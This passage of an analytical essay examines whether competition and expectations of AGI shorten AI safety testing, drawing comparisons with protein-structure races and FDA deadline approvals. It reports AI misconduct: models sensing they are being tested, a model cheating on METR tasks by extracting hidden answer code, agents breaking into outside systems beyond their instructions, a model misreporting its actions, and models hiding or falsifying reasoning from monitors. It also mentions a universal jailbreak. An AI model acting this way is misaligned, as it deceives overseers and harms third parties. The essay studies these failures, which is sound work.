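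Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributed the short periods, limited connections and expensive tests to this dependence. It also affects the evidence, since an evaluator who hopes to test the next model has a reason not to complain loudly about the last one. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the text and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR said the review hadn't changed its conclusions or tone, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

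OpenAI very likely uses more computing power to test each major model now than it did in 2023. The 200,000 GPU-hours it used to search Astra for jailbreaks suggest this, but without a comparable figure for GPT-4, outsiders can't tell how much the effort has grown. Much less is known about the effort external evaluators put in. Their reports describe budgets for individual attempts but rarely the staff hours or total computing behind an assessment, so readers can't tell how many people worked on a three-day test.

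### What the tests cover

Companies can also defend short tests by arguing that most new models differ less from their predecessors than GPT-4 did. If the previous model was safe and the new one is only slightly more capable, evaluators can check the differences instead of starting again.

METR has used this reasoning itself. After three weeks with GPT-5, it concluded that the model was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, sabotage AI development, or survive and copy itself outside human control, and that this would probably remain true after another improvement as large as the step from o3 to GPT-5. Three months later, METR only had to check whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was within that margin. It estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and judged the improvement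 small enough. Two weeks of testing is easier to justify for this narrower question.

But small steps add up, and someone has to notice when together they have used up the safety margin. METR's standard calculation gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours in June 2026, several times GPT-5's result ten months earlier, even allowing for changes METR made to its tasks in between. The argument also doesn't apply when a step is large, as with Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity.

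Another reply is that testing now starts before training ends. Evaluators of o3 received early checkpoints as well as the versions that OpenAI was considering for release, so they had more than the last few days before launch to find problems. Early testing is also safer because employees can use a model, and thieves can steal it, before its release. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports METR's view that the best time to act on any serious risks would already have passed when METR received the model. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, similarly wrote that release to the public was "no longer the important barrier for harm".

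If companies test during training, the time between the final checkpoint and the launch understates how much testing they do. Outsiders can count this earlier testing only if the companies say what they tested and when. Early results also describe an unfinished model. SecureBio spent its eight days with GPT-5.5 testing two checkpoints that differed slightly from the released version, and it planned to repeat its evaluation on that version. Charnock and colleagues point out that longer evaluation periods can make such differences larger, because a model that evaluators receive 20 business days before launch has more time to change.

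The UK AI Security Institute's work on GPT-5.5 shows why evaluators also need the final version. In six hours, its experts developed a universal jailbreak, a single technique that got harmful answers to every malicious cybersecurity question OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards, but the institute couldn't confirm whether the final version worked because of an error in the configuration OpenAI sent back. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word. OpenAI reported that outside testers in campaigns it organised had tried the final version, and that it blocked every serious jailbreak they had confirmed. This offers some reassurance, though OpenAI reported the results itself.

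Some kinds of coverage have clearly improved. For o3, OpenAI shared part of its own test results with METR. For GPT-5, it also let METR read the model's reasoning in some tests and answered a list of questions about training. METR said this information made it much more confident in its conclusions than it had been in earlier evaluations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint, the raw reasoning, a version without safeguards and information about misbehaviour inside OpenAI. Testing versions without refusals also addresses part of the Financial Times's criticism, but it doesn't show what a model could learn from further training on dangerous material, which was the purpose of the fine-tuned tests OpenAI had promised.

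Better access can make up for some lost time. For example, a tester who can see the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word needs fewer attempts to get a precise result. But Charnock and colleagues warn that one kind of access can't fully replace another, and that evaluators with only a few days may not have time to read the extra information they receive.

The same tests have also become less informative because models increasingly recognise them. In 22.1% of GPT-5.5's test samples, Apollo found clear signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. To find out whether a model is behaving well because it suspects a test, evaluators have to design more convincing situations, which takes time. Apollo declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected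 developing the necessary experiments to take too long.

GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave the estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures robust. It based its judgment that Sol was not far ahead of other models partly on test results OpenAI had shared and the general trend in AI progress.

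Another two weeks with the same tasks would not have solved METR's problem, because Sol would have kept cheating. METR would have needed tasks that are harder to cheat on, and time to write them before it received the model. It also warned that future models that misbehave less in tests may only have learned to hide it better. To tell the difference, METR says, evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems, which a traditional evaluation before release doesn't give them.

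## Does pressure cause the haste?

Even a full list of how long each company tested each model wouldn't show why some tests were short. OpenAI may have given METR two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because the company was in a hurry, or because the model was a modest update and two weeks seemed enough. To tell which, researchers would need to know how long OpenAI would have allowed without pressure. They can't observe that, so they have to estimate it from otherwise similar cases where the pressure was weaker.

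### Why the AI record can't settle it

Few such cases exist in the AI industry. The length of the evaluation period is public for little more than a dozen models from three companies, and planned launch dates are mostly private.

The possible causes have also grown together. Between GPT-4's release in 2023 and Astra's in 2026, several company heads came to expect AGI sooner, rivals caught up with OpenAI, and companies automated more of their tests. Each of these could shorten an evaluation, but automation could do so without making it any less thorough. A statistician might try to separate them with the equation

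T = a + b₁E + b₂R + b₃A + error

where T is the length of the evaluation period, E is how strongly the company expects AGI soon, R is the strength of its rivals and A is the amount of automation. The estimate of b₁ becomes less certain the more closely E follows the other two. If R and A together account for 90% of the variation in E, she needs ten times as many launches to measure b₁ as precisely as she could if the three were unrelated. A dozen launches would then tell her about as much as one or two.

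Test results can also affect how long a company tests. It may stop early because it has found nothing alarming, or keep testing because it has found something that is, so a short evaluation can be a sign that the model is harmless.

Other fields have far more data than AI does. Structural biology shows how competition affects careful work, and drug regulation shows how deadlines affect decisions.

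### Races to solve protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They usually grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and build a model that fits the resulting pattern. Teams that take more time tend to get better crystals and a better model, but they risk another team publishing first.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, describe this choice mathematically. A scientist picks the working time m that gives the largest value of

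e^(−rm) · P · Q(m) · [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂]

The first term reflects the scientist's impatience. P is the project's potential, meaning how much the result would matter if done perfectly, and Q(m) is the quality of the work, which rises with time but ever more slowly. The scientist finishes first with probability π and gets a share θ₁ of the credit if she does, or a smaller share θ₂ if she doesn't. Working longer improves the quality but lowers her chance of finishing first.

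P, the project's importance, multiplies everything else, so importance alone gives scientists no reason to work faster. They hurry important projects because these attract more competitors, which makes each extra month of work riskier.

To test this, Hill and Stein used 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. They measured each project's potential by predicting its citations from facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it. They measured quality by combining three technical scores, such as how detailed the X-ray data were. The archive calculates or checks these scores, so scientists can't inflate them.

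Hill and Stein then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. Among university and industry scientists, the high-potential projects were about 60% more likely to involve a race between teams. They were also finished about two and a half months sooner, out of a typical 22 months, and were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Hill and Stein measured time from the X-ray session, which leaves out growing the crystals, a step that can take the longest.

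Important proteins might simply be harder to solve well. Adjusting for protein size reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, but size doesn't capture every difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many proteins as possible and care less about being first. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. If difficulty explained the whole pattern, the quality of their structures should have fallen as steeply with rising potential as it did for other scientists.

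The genomics groups and the other teams did about equally well on low-potential proteins, but as potential increased, quality fell less steeply in the genomics groups. After subtracting the pattern in the genomics groups, Hill and Stein estimate that competition shortens high-potential projects by more than four months and lowers their quality by 0.4 standard deviations. They consider the estimate cautious because the genomics groups may compete a little too. But those groups also worked on smaller and simpler proteins, and the subtraction is valid only if hidden difficulties affect both kinds of team alike.

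Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined a project. Some, chosen at random, were told that a rival team was almost certainly working on it, and the others that this was unlikely. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months instead of 17. Their score for planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower, though the drop was between 5% and 10% for repeating key experiments or adding new ones. Only about a tenth of the biologists invited gave complete answers, and people may not like to admit that they would skip checks. But if the answers are roughly right, scientists can work in a third less time and still do nearly all the checks they would otherwise do, which is another reason not to judge AI companies' testing by the number of days alone.

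These races are not winner-takes-all. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish. Scientists hurried anyway, so an AI company might also cut corners even if it doesn't believe, as the simplest race models assume, that second place is worthless.

By one common standard, about 35% of the protein structures from universities and industry were too coarse for designing drugs. Later teams recovered roughly three quarters of the quality lost to racing, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming $120,000 per structure.

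### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works under deadlines even though it has no competitors. Drug companies have paid it fees since 1992, and in return it promises to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months.

*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined whether drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines were less safe than others. It counted a drug as having a serious problem if the drug later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest. In the paper's first version, 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline had such a problem, compared with 3% of the others.

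The FDA pointed out errors in the data. Daniel Carpenter, the lead author, admitted that the study had missed four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. He released his raw data and a 151-page memo. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Carpenter stood by his conclusion. An FDA spokesperson said the agency hadn't yet had a chance to review the new analysis.

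The correction matters because serious problems were rare. The new percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so counting a few missed warnings was enough to cut the ratio between the groups' rates from nearly 5:1 to 3:1. By a standard calculation, the ten-point difference has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so it is probably real but could be anywhere from about 2 to 18 points.

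It is less certain that the deadlines caused the safety problems. Reviewers take longer over doubtful drugs, so these drugs would tend to reach the deadline even if nobody hurried. A follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that decisions piled up just before deadlines, and that drugs approved then again had more safety problems. The pile-up suggests that the deadlines changed when the FDA decided, but reviewers might still have left the hardest cases until last.

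Calendar dates give a better test, because the year ends at the same time for easy and difficult drugs. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, although no explicit quota requires this. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) puts the December surges at about 20% of all approvals. Drugs approved in these surges led to more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, particularly those regulators had rushed most. Regulators still choose which applications to finish before Christmas, so this isn't a random experiment either. But difficult drugs should normally take longer to approve, so difficulty is a poor explanation for the harm from drugs that were approved unusually fast.

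### What carries over to AI

Hill and Stein would expect another field to behave like the one they studied if it met three conditions. Researchers must agree in advance on which projects are valuable, losing a race must carry a penalty, and quality must come from steady effort over time. AI companies seem to meet the first two, since they compete to build similar general-purpose models and can lose customers when a rival's is better. Safety testing meets the third only in part, because more computers can speed up the automated tests. Competition is therefore more likely to damage the slow, manual part of an evaluation than the automated part.

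Faster work isn't always worse, even in structural biology. Structural genomics groups finished their structures more than a year sooner on average than other scientists, probably in part because they seldom wrote papers, and the structures were about as good or better. An AI company can likewise launch a model earlier without cutting its safety tests.

AI developers usually decide for themselves when to release a model. FDA reviewers earn nothing from a drug's sales, yet the drugs they approved near a deadline had more problems, so pressure could do more damage at a company that profits from its own launches. But an AI company can usually postpone a launch itself, whereas the FDA had agreed its deadlines with the drug industry. It is unclear from the drug studies which difference matters more.

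Of the measures used to study haste in other fields, quality is the hardest to reproduce for AI. The Protein Data Bank scores every structure by the same rules, and drug regulators keep records of warnings and withdrawals for many years. There is no shared score for how well a company has tested an AI model, and companies often replace models within months, before slow harms can appear. Even with perfect records of testing time, a researcher would struggle to show that shorter testing had made a model more dangerous.

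The evidence from biology and drug review makes it more believable that rivals and fixed dates reduce care at AI companies, but it doesn't show by how much. It also isn't direct evidence about the effect of expecting AGI, since biologists and drug reviewers hurried without expecting a transformation of that kind.

### Do expectations of AGI add anything?

Ordinary competition may be enough to explain the haste. If AI companies behave like the scientists in Hill and Stein's model, a bigger prize won't make them hurry unless it brings in more rivals or makes losing worse. Expecting AGI could do both, because it attracts investors who fund new competitors and may persuade executives that the company in second place will never catch up.

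The effects of AGI expectations and competition are hard to measure separately because those expectations can increase competition. Suppose investors who expect AGI fund a fourth competitor, and its launches make the other three hurry. A study that compared only periods with the same number of competitors would miss this effect and wrongly suggest that expectations of AGI didn't matter. Holding competition constant captures only the other effects of those expectations, such as those that come through executives' own fears.

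The months after GPT-5's launch in August 2025 provide a rough test of whether expectations of imminent AGI set the pace of releases. Users were disappointed with the model, and forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, moved to later dates for AGI. If such expectations set the pace, companies should have slowed their releases.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to have released models about as often in late 2025 as they did earlier in the year. Between 29 September and 11 December, they released at least six: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Between 31 January and 16 April, a period of about the same length, they released at least five, including GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

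This comparison is only suggestive, and choosing different dates or counting minor versions differently would change the totals. Metaculus forecasts also come from its users, who don't set launch dates, and the executives who do may not have changed their minds. Even if they had, the models for that autumn were probably already in development, and the companies still had to pay for computing capacity they had ordered earlier. A change in expectations might take a year or more to affect releases, and by then forecasts had moved again.

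GPT-5 may also have affected both AGI forecasts and release timing. Its poor reception gave forecasters a reason to push their dates back and OpenAI a reason to release an improved version quickly. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier after rapid progress at Anthropic, so the effect of new models on expectations was at least as clear as the effect of expectations on releases.

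### Data that would separate the causes

The most useful records would be companies' internal launch plans, with the date of every change and the number of testing days planned before and after it. A researcher would also need to know when the people in charge expected AGI at each point, preferably from private memos, because public forecasts can be partly meant for investors or governments. She could then estimate

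D = a + bR + cF + dRF + error

where D is the number of testing days the company cut when it revised its plan. R is 1 if a rival had just released a strong model and 0 otherwise, and F is how many years closer the company's leaders had moved their date for AGI since the last plan. The coefficient b shows what a rival's launch does when the leaders' forecast hasn't changed, and c shows what a changed forecast does when no rival has launched anything. If d is positive, a rival's launch costs more testing time when AGI has come to seem closer. The records would have to include plans that stayed the same or gained testing days, since a sample made up only of rushed launches would exaggerate the effects.

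Different products at the same company could serve as a comparison group, much as the genomics teams did in biology. An image generator may face strong competition but have little to do with reaching AGI, while a general reasoning model faces competition and is also relevant to AGI. If fear of losing the race to AGI adds to the pressure, a company can be expected to cut a larger share of the planned tests for the reasoning model than for the image generator when rivals are equally close behind in both markets. The comparison would have to account for reasoning models needing more safety tests to begin with.

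Researchers could run an experiment like Hill and Stein's without confidential documents. They could randomly show each participating AI company employee one of four imaginary launches, with a rival close behind or far away and AGI expected in two years or twenty, and ask which tests they would finish before release. The answers would show what staff think they would do, which may differ from what their executives decide. Recruiting enough people would also be hard. Hill and Stein needed about 300 biologists to detect a small drop in quality checks, more than ten times as many people as Field and colleagues could persuade to discuss automated AI research.

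## When the expectation of AGI delays a release

Employees in such an experiment might ask for more tests after reading that AGI was two years away. A model close to AGI could do far more damage than an ordinary chatbot, so a company that expects AGI soon has a reason to delay a release as well as a reason to hurry. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models and paused some training, citing safety.

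### Why a dangerous model costs more to release

A company that delays a launch gives up some income, C. In return it gets time to lower the chance of a serious accident from p₀ to p₁. If the accident would cost the company L, the delay pays for itself when

(p₀ − p₁)L > C

A six-week delay might cost Anthropic roughly $1.9 billion, as estimated earlier. If an accident would cost the company $10 billion in damages and lost customers, the delay makes financial sense only if the extra work lowers the chance of that accident by at least 19 percentage points. But if the accident would destroy the company, the loss is the value of all its shares, about $1.5 trillion in late November, and lowering the chance by 0.13 points is enough. So a chief executive who sees the next model as a slightly better product should launch it, while one who thinks it could cause a catastrophe should wait, even if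 both would lose the same income by waiting.

A delay is useful only if the company can use the time to reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He compares studying the dangers of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in these ways, so he thinks researchers could now learn a lot from an extra year or two.

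Lawsuits could account for much of the loss from an accident. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. If a company's staff record a fault while testing a model before launch, an injured customer can argue that the company knew about it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, said nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes it knows sometimes fail.

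A company can also lose staff. On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to WYSO. Hindustan Times reports that Evan Hubinger, a leading scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Drake Thomas, who works on safety there, wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of survival. Financial rewards may do little to keep employees like these. But Coxon objected to the race as a whole, so delaying one release might not have kept him.

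The accidents also led to government investigations. By 12 September more than 15 US states had opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Senator Josh Hawley had announced another. But that attack happened during testing, as did the break-ins by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models that KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists. Postponing a public launch would not have prevented any of them. The year's accidents therefore gave companies a stronger reason to be careful with training and testing than to hold back a finished product.

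### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It withheld the full model, saying people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, and published a version less than a tenth the size. Two larger versions followed in May and August. OpenAI released the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

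Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 to get attention. GPT-2 was nowhere near AGI, but OpenAI had already predicted in its Charter that safety concerns would reduce what it could publish, and it treated the staged release partly as practice for more powerful models.

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in mid-2022 and kept it for internal research, partly because it didn't want to start a race. OpenAI started one that November by launching ChatGPT, and had a huge lead with consumers by the time Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Waiting hurt Anthropic's position in the market and probably delayed the race by a few months at most.

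### Restrictions, pauses and a cancelled model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the model had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Because the model was so good at hacking, Anthropic restricted its release so that selected organisations could find and repair flaws in important software first. Landolt and colleagues studied this kind of head start for defenders.

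Later delays followed accidents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and postponed parts of Astra's launch. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its evaluation runs and disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations. On 31 August it said it had halted outside tests of Claude's hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

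In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had again exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without permission. The company paused the training of its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Days later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had been aiming for an October launch, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), an article in The Wall Street Journal. The model was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was more likely than its predecessor to go ahead without the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe, and it was less honest about what it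 had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

The improvement and the first fault may be closely related, because an agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle will also meet more that someone put there on purpose. Beaumont reports that OpenAI saw a need to balance the model's persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI launched a related model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and decided to work on the safety of later models instead of repairing the cancelled one. It released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Customers therefore waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new Astra than they would have under the October plan. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed the cancellation but told the Science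 Media Centre that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily fix it. OpenAI would need evidence from different tests to show that GPT-6.2 was more trustworthy.

A week after the GPT-6.2 launch, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had even more powerful models internally. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, because researchers had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some models hid their reasoning from the humans monitoring them or wrote a misleading version of it.

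Some of Mills's sources thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety. The sources were anonymous, and "many" employees could mean a majority or a few dozen people in companies with thousands of staff. But the sources described specific faults, one of which resembles what OpenAI had admitted about GPT-6.1 Astra.

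OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model. Neither company announced a general halt to releases.

Amodei gave details of that delay on 30 November. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that he said it was meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and improve its alignment. He said that no accident had prompted the decision. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security work and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

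Reports disagree about how Anthropic handled its releases. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, but adds that the company had kept releasing new models in recent months. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists pausing launches among the steps Anthropic had already taken. This could mean that Anthropic paused only particular models, such as Mythos Preview, which would be more consistent with its release of new models to customers that autumn.

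Of these decisions, the pretraining delay is the best evidence that expecting AGI can slow a company down. A company with no opinion about AGI might also have cancelled an agent that lied to its users, but it would have had less reason to delay training a model before anything had gone wrong.

### Slowing down alone

Many people in the industry doubt that one company can slow down for long by itself. That summer more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios, the signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single company from slowing down. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's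 language, so it wasn't simply a revolt against management.

Amodei published his essay on 12 September and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he feared it would move too fast for people to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as the ones in that attack could take over the entire internet.

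Anthropic would admit embedded outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. For a real slowdown, Amodei wanted AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. He was asking companies to take enough time to make their models safe, not to stop training them. He argued that if they all did so, they wouldn't lose their commercial advantage. But he warned that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support.

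That support didn't come at once. Donald Trump blamed "negative forces" for bringing up dangers that he said wouldn't happen. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance of the technology.

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone in 2026, which doesn't quite fit Axios's description of the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would do better by carrying on regardless of what the others did, so none would slow down alone. The two companies evidently thought that a few weeks of extra safety work, or the goodwill it earned them, was worth the lost time. They would be more likely to need an agreement for a year's delay, because a rival could release several better models in that time.

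In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on development and published internal measurements to support the idea. He admitted that competitors would see more clearly from the figures where OpenAI stood, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. This is another small sacrifice that a company in a strict prisoner's dilemma wouldn't make.

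### Danger as advertising

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling investors that the model is powerful. Critics made this complaint about GPT-2 and again in 2026. Hindustan Times mentions sceptics who regard earlier warnings about job losses, from Amodei and others, as marketing stunts. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to list its shares, while telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. A leading company can also benefit from a collective slowdown, because its rivals have less chance to catch up.

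Sceptics of the companies' motives can point to the timing of their announcements. In June, three days after confidentially filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it was on a path towards recursive self-improvement and called for a way to slow or pause AI. Less than a week later, Altman and Pachocki published a similar post about automating AI research on the same day that OpenAI announced its own filing. The timing doesn't prove what motivated either company, since both were often writing about these dangers that summer.

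However, some of the disclosures were poor advertising. Businesses might be impressed by a model that is too good at hacking, but few want an agent that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI also made its admissions while state investigators were looking into its conduct, so it had little to gain commercially from revealing more faults.

Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. That objection is harder to answer than a charge of insincerity, because an honest executive can still misjudge a risk when caution would cost the company money.

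For release dates, a company's actions matter more than its stated reasons. GPT-6.1 Astra stayed off the market, whatever OpenAI's motives. Motives matter more for predicting the next decision. A company that delays for the sake of its reputation will probably stop delaying when the publicity turns bad or the delay becomes expensive, while one that fears a catastrophe has a reason to continue.

OpenAI may also have had an ordinary product reason to cancel. It expected its later models to be more capable than GPT-6.1 Astra, so it was skipping one version in a rapid series. If the next model had been a year away, cancelling would have lost OpenAI far more and would be stronger evidence of how much it was willing to give up for safety.

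### How much time the delays gained

Denis Newman-Griffis, who studies AI in health at the University of Sheffield, welcomed OpenAI's decision but complained that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". The delays were modest. OpenAI's August pause was short and partial, and its customers had a new Astra by mid-November despite the second pause. Anthropic's November announcement applied to one stage of one future model, and Rojas notes that it didn't affect the models already on sale.

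According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At double speed, the 46 weeks left in a year after a six-week delay would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. In practice, Anthropic would lose less than six weeks of progress, because it can do other research while pretraining is delayed.

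Amodei considers a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch AI puts a typical model's lead at about seven weeks, which supports his view. He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

A late start doesn't guarantee a late release. If Anthropic kept whatever launch date it had in mind, it would have to cut six weeks from the later stages, which include pre-release safety testing, so the delay would have moved time from one safety task to another.

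Scripps News quotes Amodei on "costly delays" in launching Anthropic's models, both commercially and inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead to act on its principles. thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't, and argues that even its best practices fall well short of what the danger requires.

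Cancelling a model may have reduced OpenAI's sales, which were flat in October and November, but the weak reception of GPT-6.2 may instead explain this, and nobody outside the company knows how well the cancelled model would have sold. The loss of staff time is more certain. Anthropic reassigned people largely from the teams that make its models more capable, and they can't do both jobs at once.

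### Models that stay inside the company

A company can use a model internally without releasing it to customers. After Amodei's first essay, Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. By November, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating the same option. Mills reports that some of them would keep the most powerful models inside the companies and offer outsiders products built on them for business, science or mathematics.

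Both companies had already shown how useful an unreleased model can be. A mathematician at Anthropic used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Exame reports that two communities that check proofs by computer said they had verified it. A company that expects AGI soon may value this kind of work, and help building its next model, more than the income from an early release.

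Keeping a model internal can prevent some harms, such as criminals using it or the model misleading millions of customers, but it doesn't stop the model from breaking into other systems during testing. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI as saying that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they broke into three organisations.

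A public release also brings scrutiny. Outside evaluators usually get access because a launch is coming, the company publishes a system card, and customers report faults that its testers missed. If the company cancels the launch but keeps using the model, it may lose all three checks. The public statements about GPT-6.1 Astra covered its release but not how much OpenAI's staff would use it, although Jain said OpenAI was committed to making the model safe in internal testing as well.

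Anthropic accepts the general point. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," its spokesperson told Mills. In November the company introduced an experimental rule requiring it to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable successors. Two weeks is a noticeable part of a seven-week lead, and the rule slows the activity that appears to matter most in the race models. But Anthropic can change this voluntary rule at any time, and can still use the model internally for other purposes during the wait. Mathur reports that Amodei also wants a law requiring companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and allowing regulators to forbid either.

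## Company policies and laws on evaluation before release

Anthropic can rewrite its own 14-day rule, and most rules on testing AI models share this weakness. A company can easily keep such a rule while its competitors are quiet, but keeping it is harder when a rival has just launched a better model. The largest developers have written down some of what they might do in that case.

### OpenAI's rival clause

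OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards before the company deploys a model rated High. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The version of April 2025 contains an exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that kind of risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions:

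- OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done.
- It must judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must acknowledge the change publicly.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support this claim.

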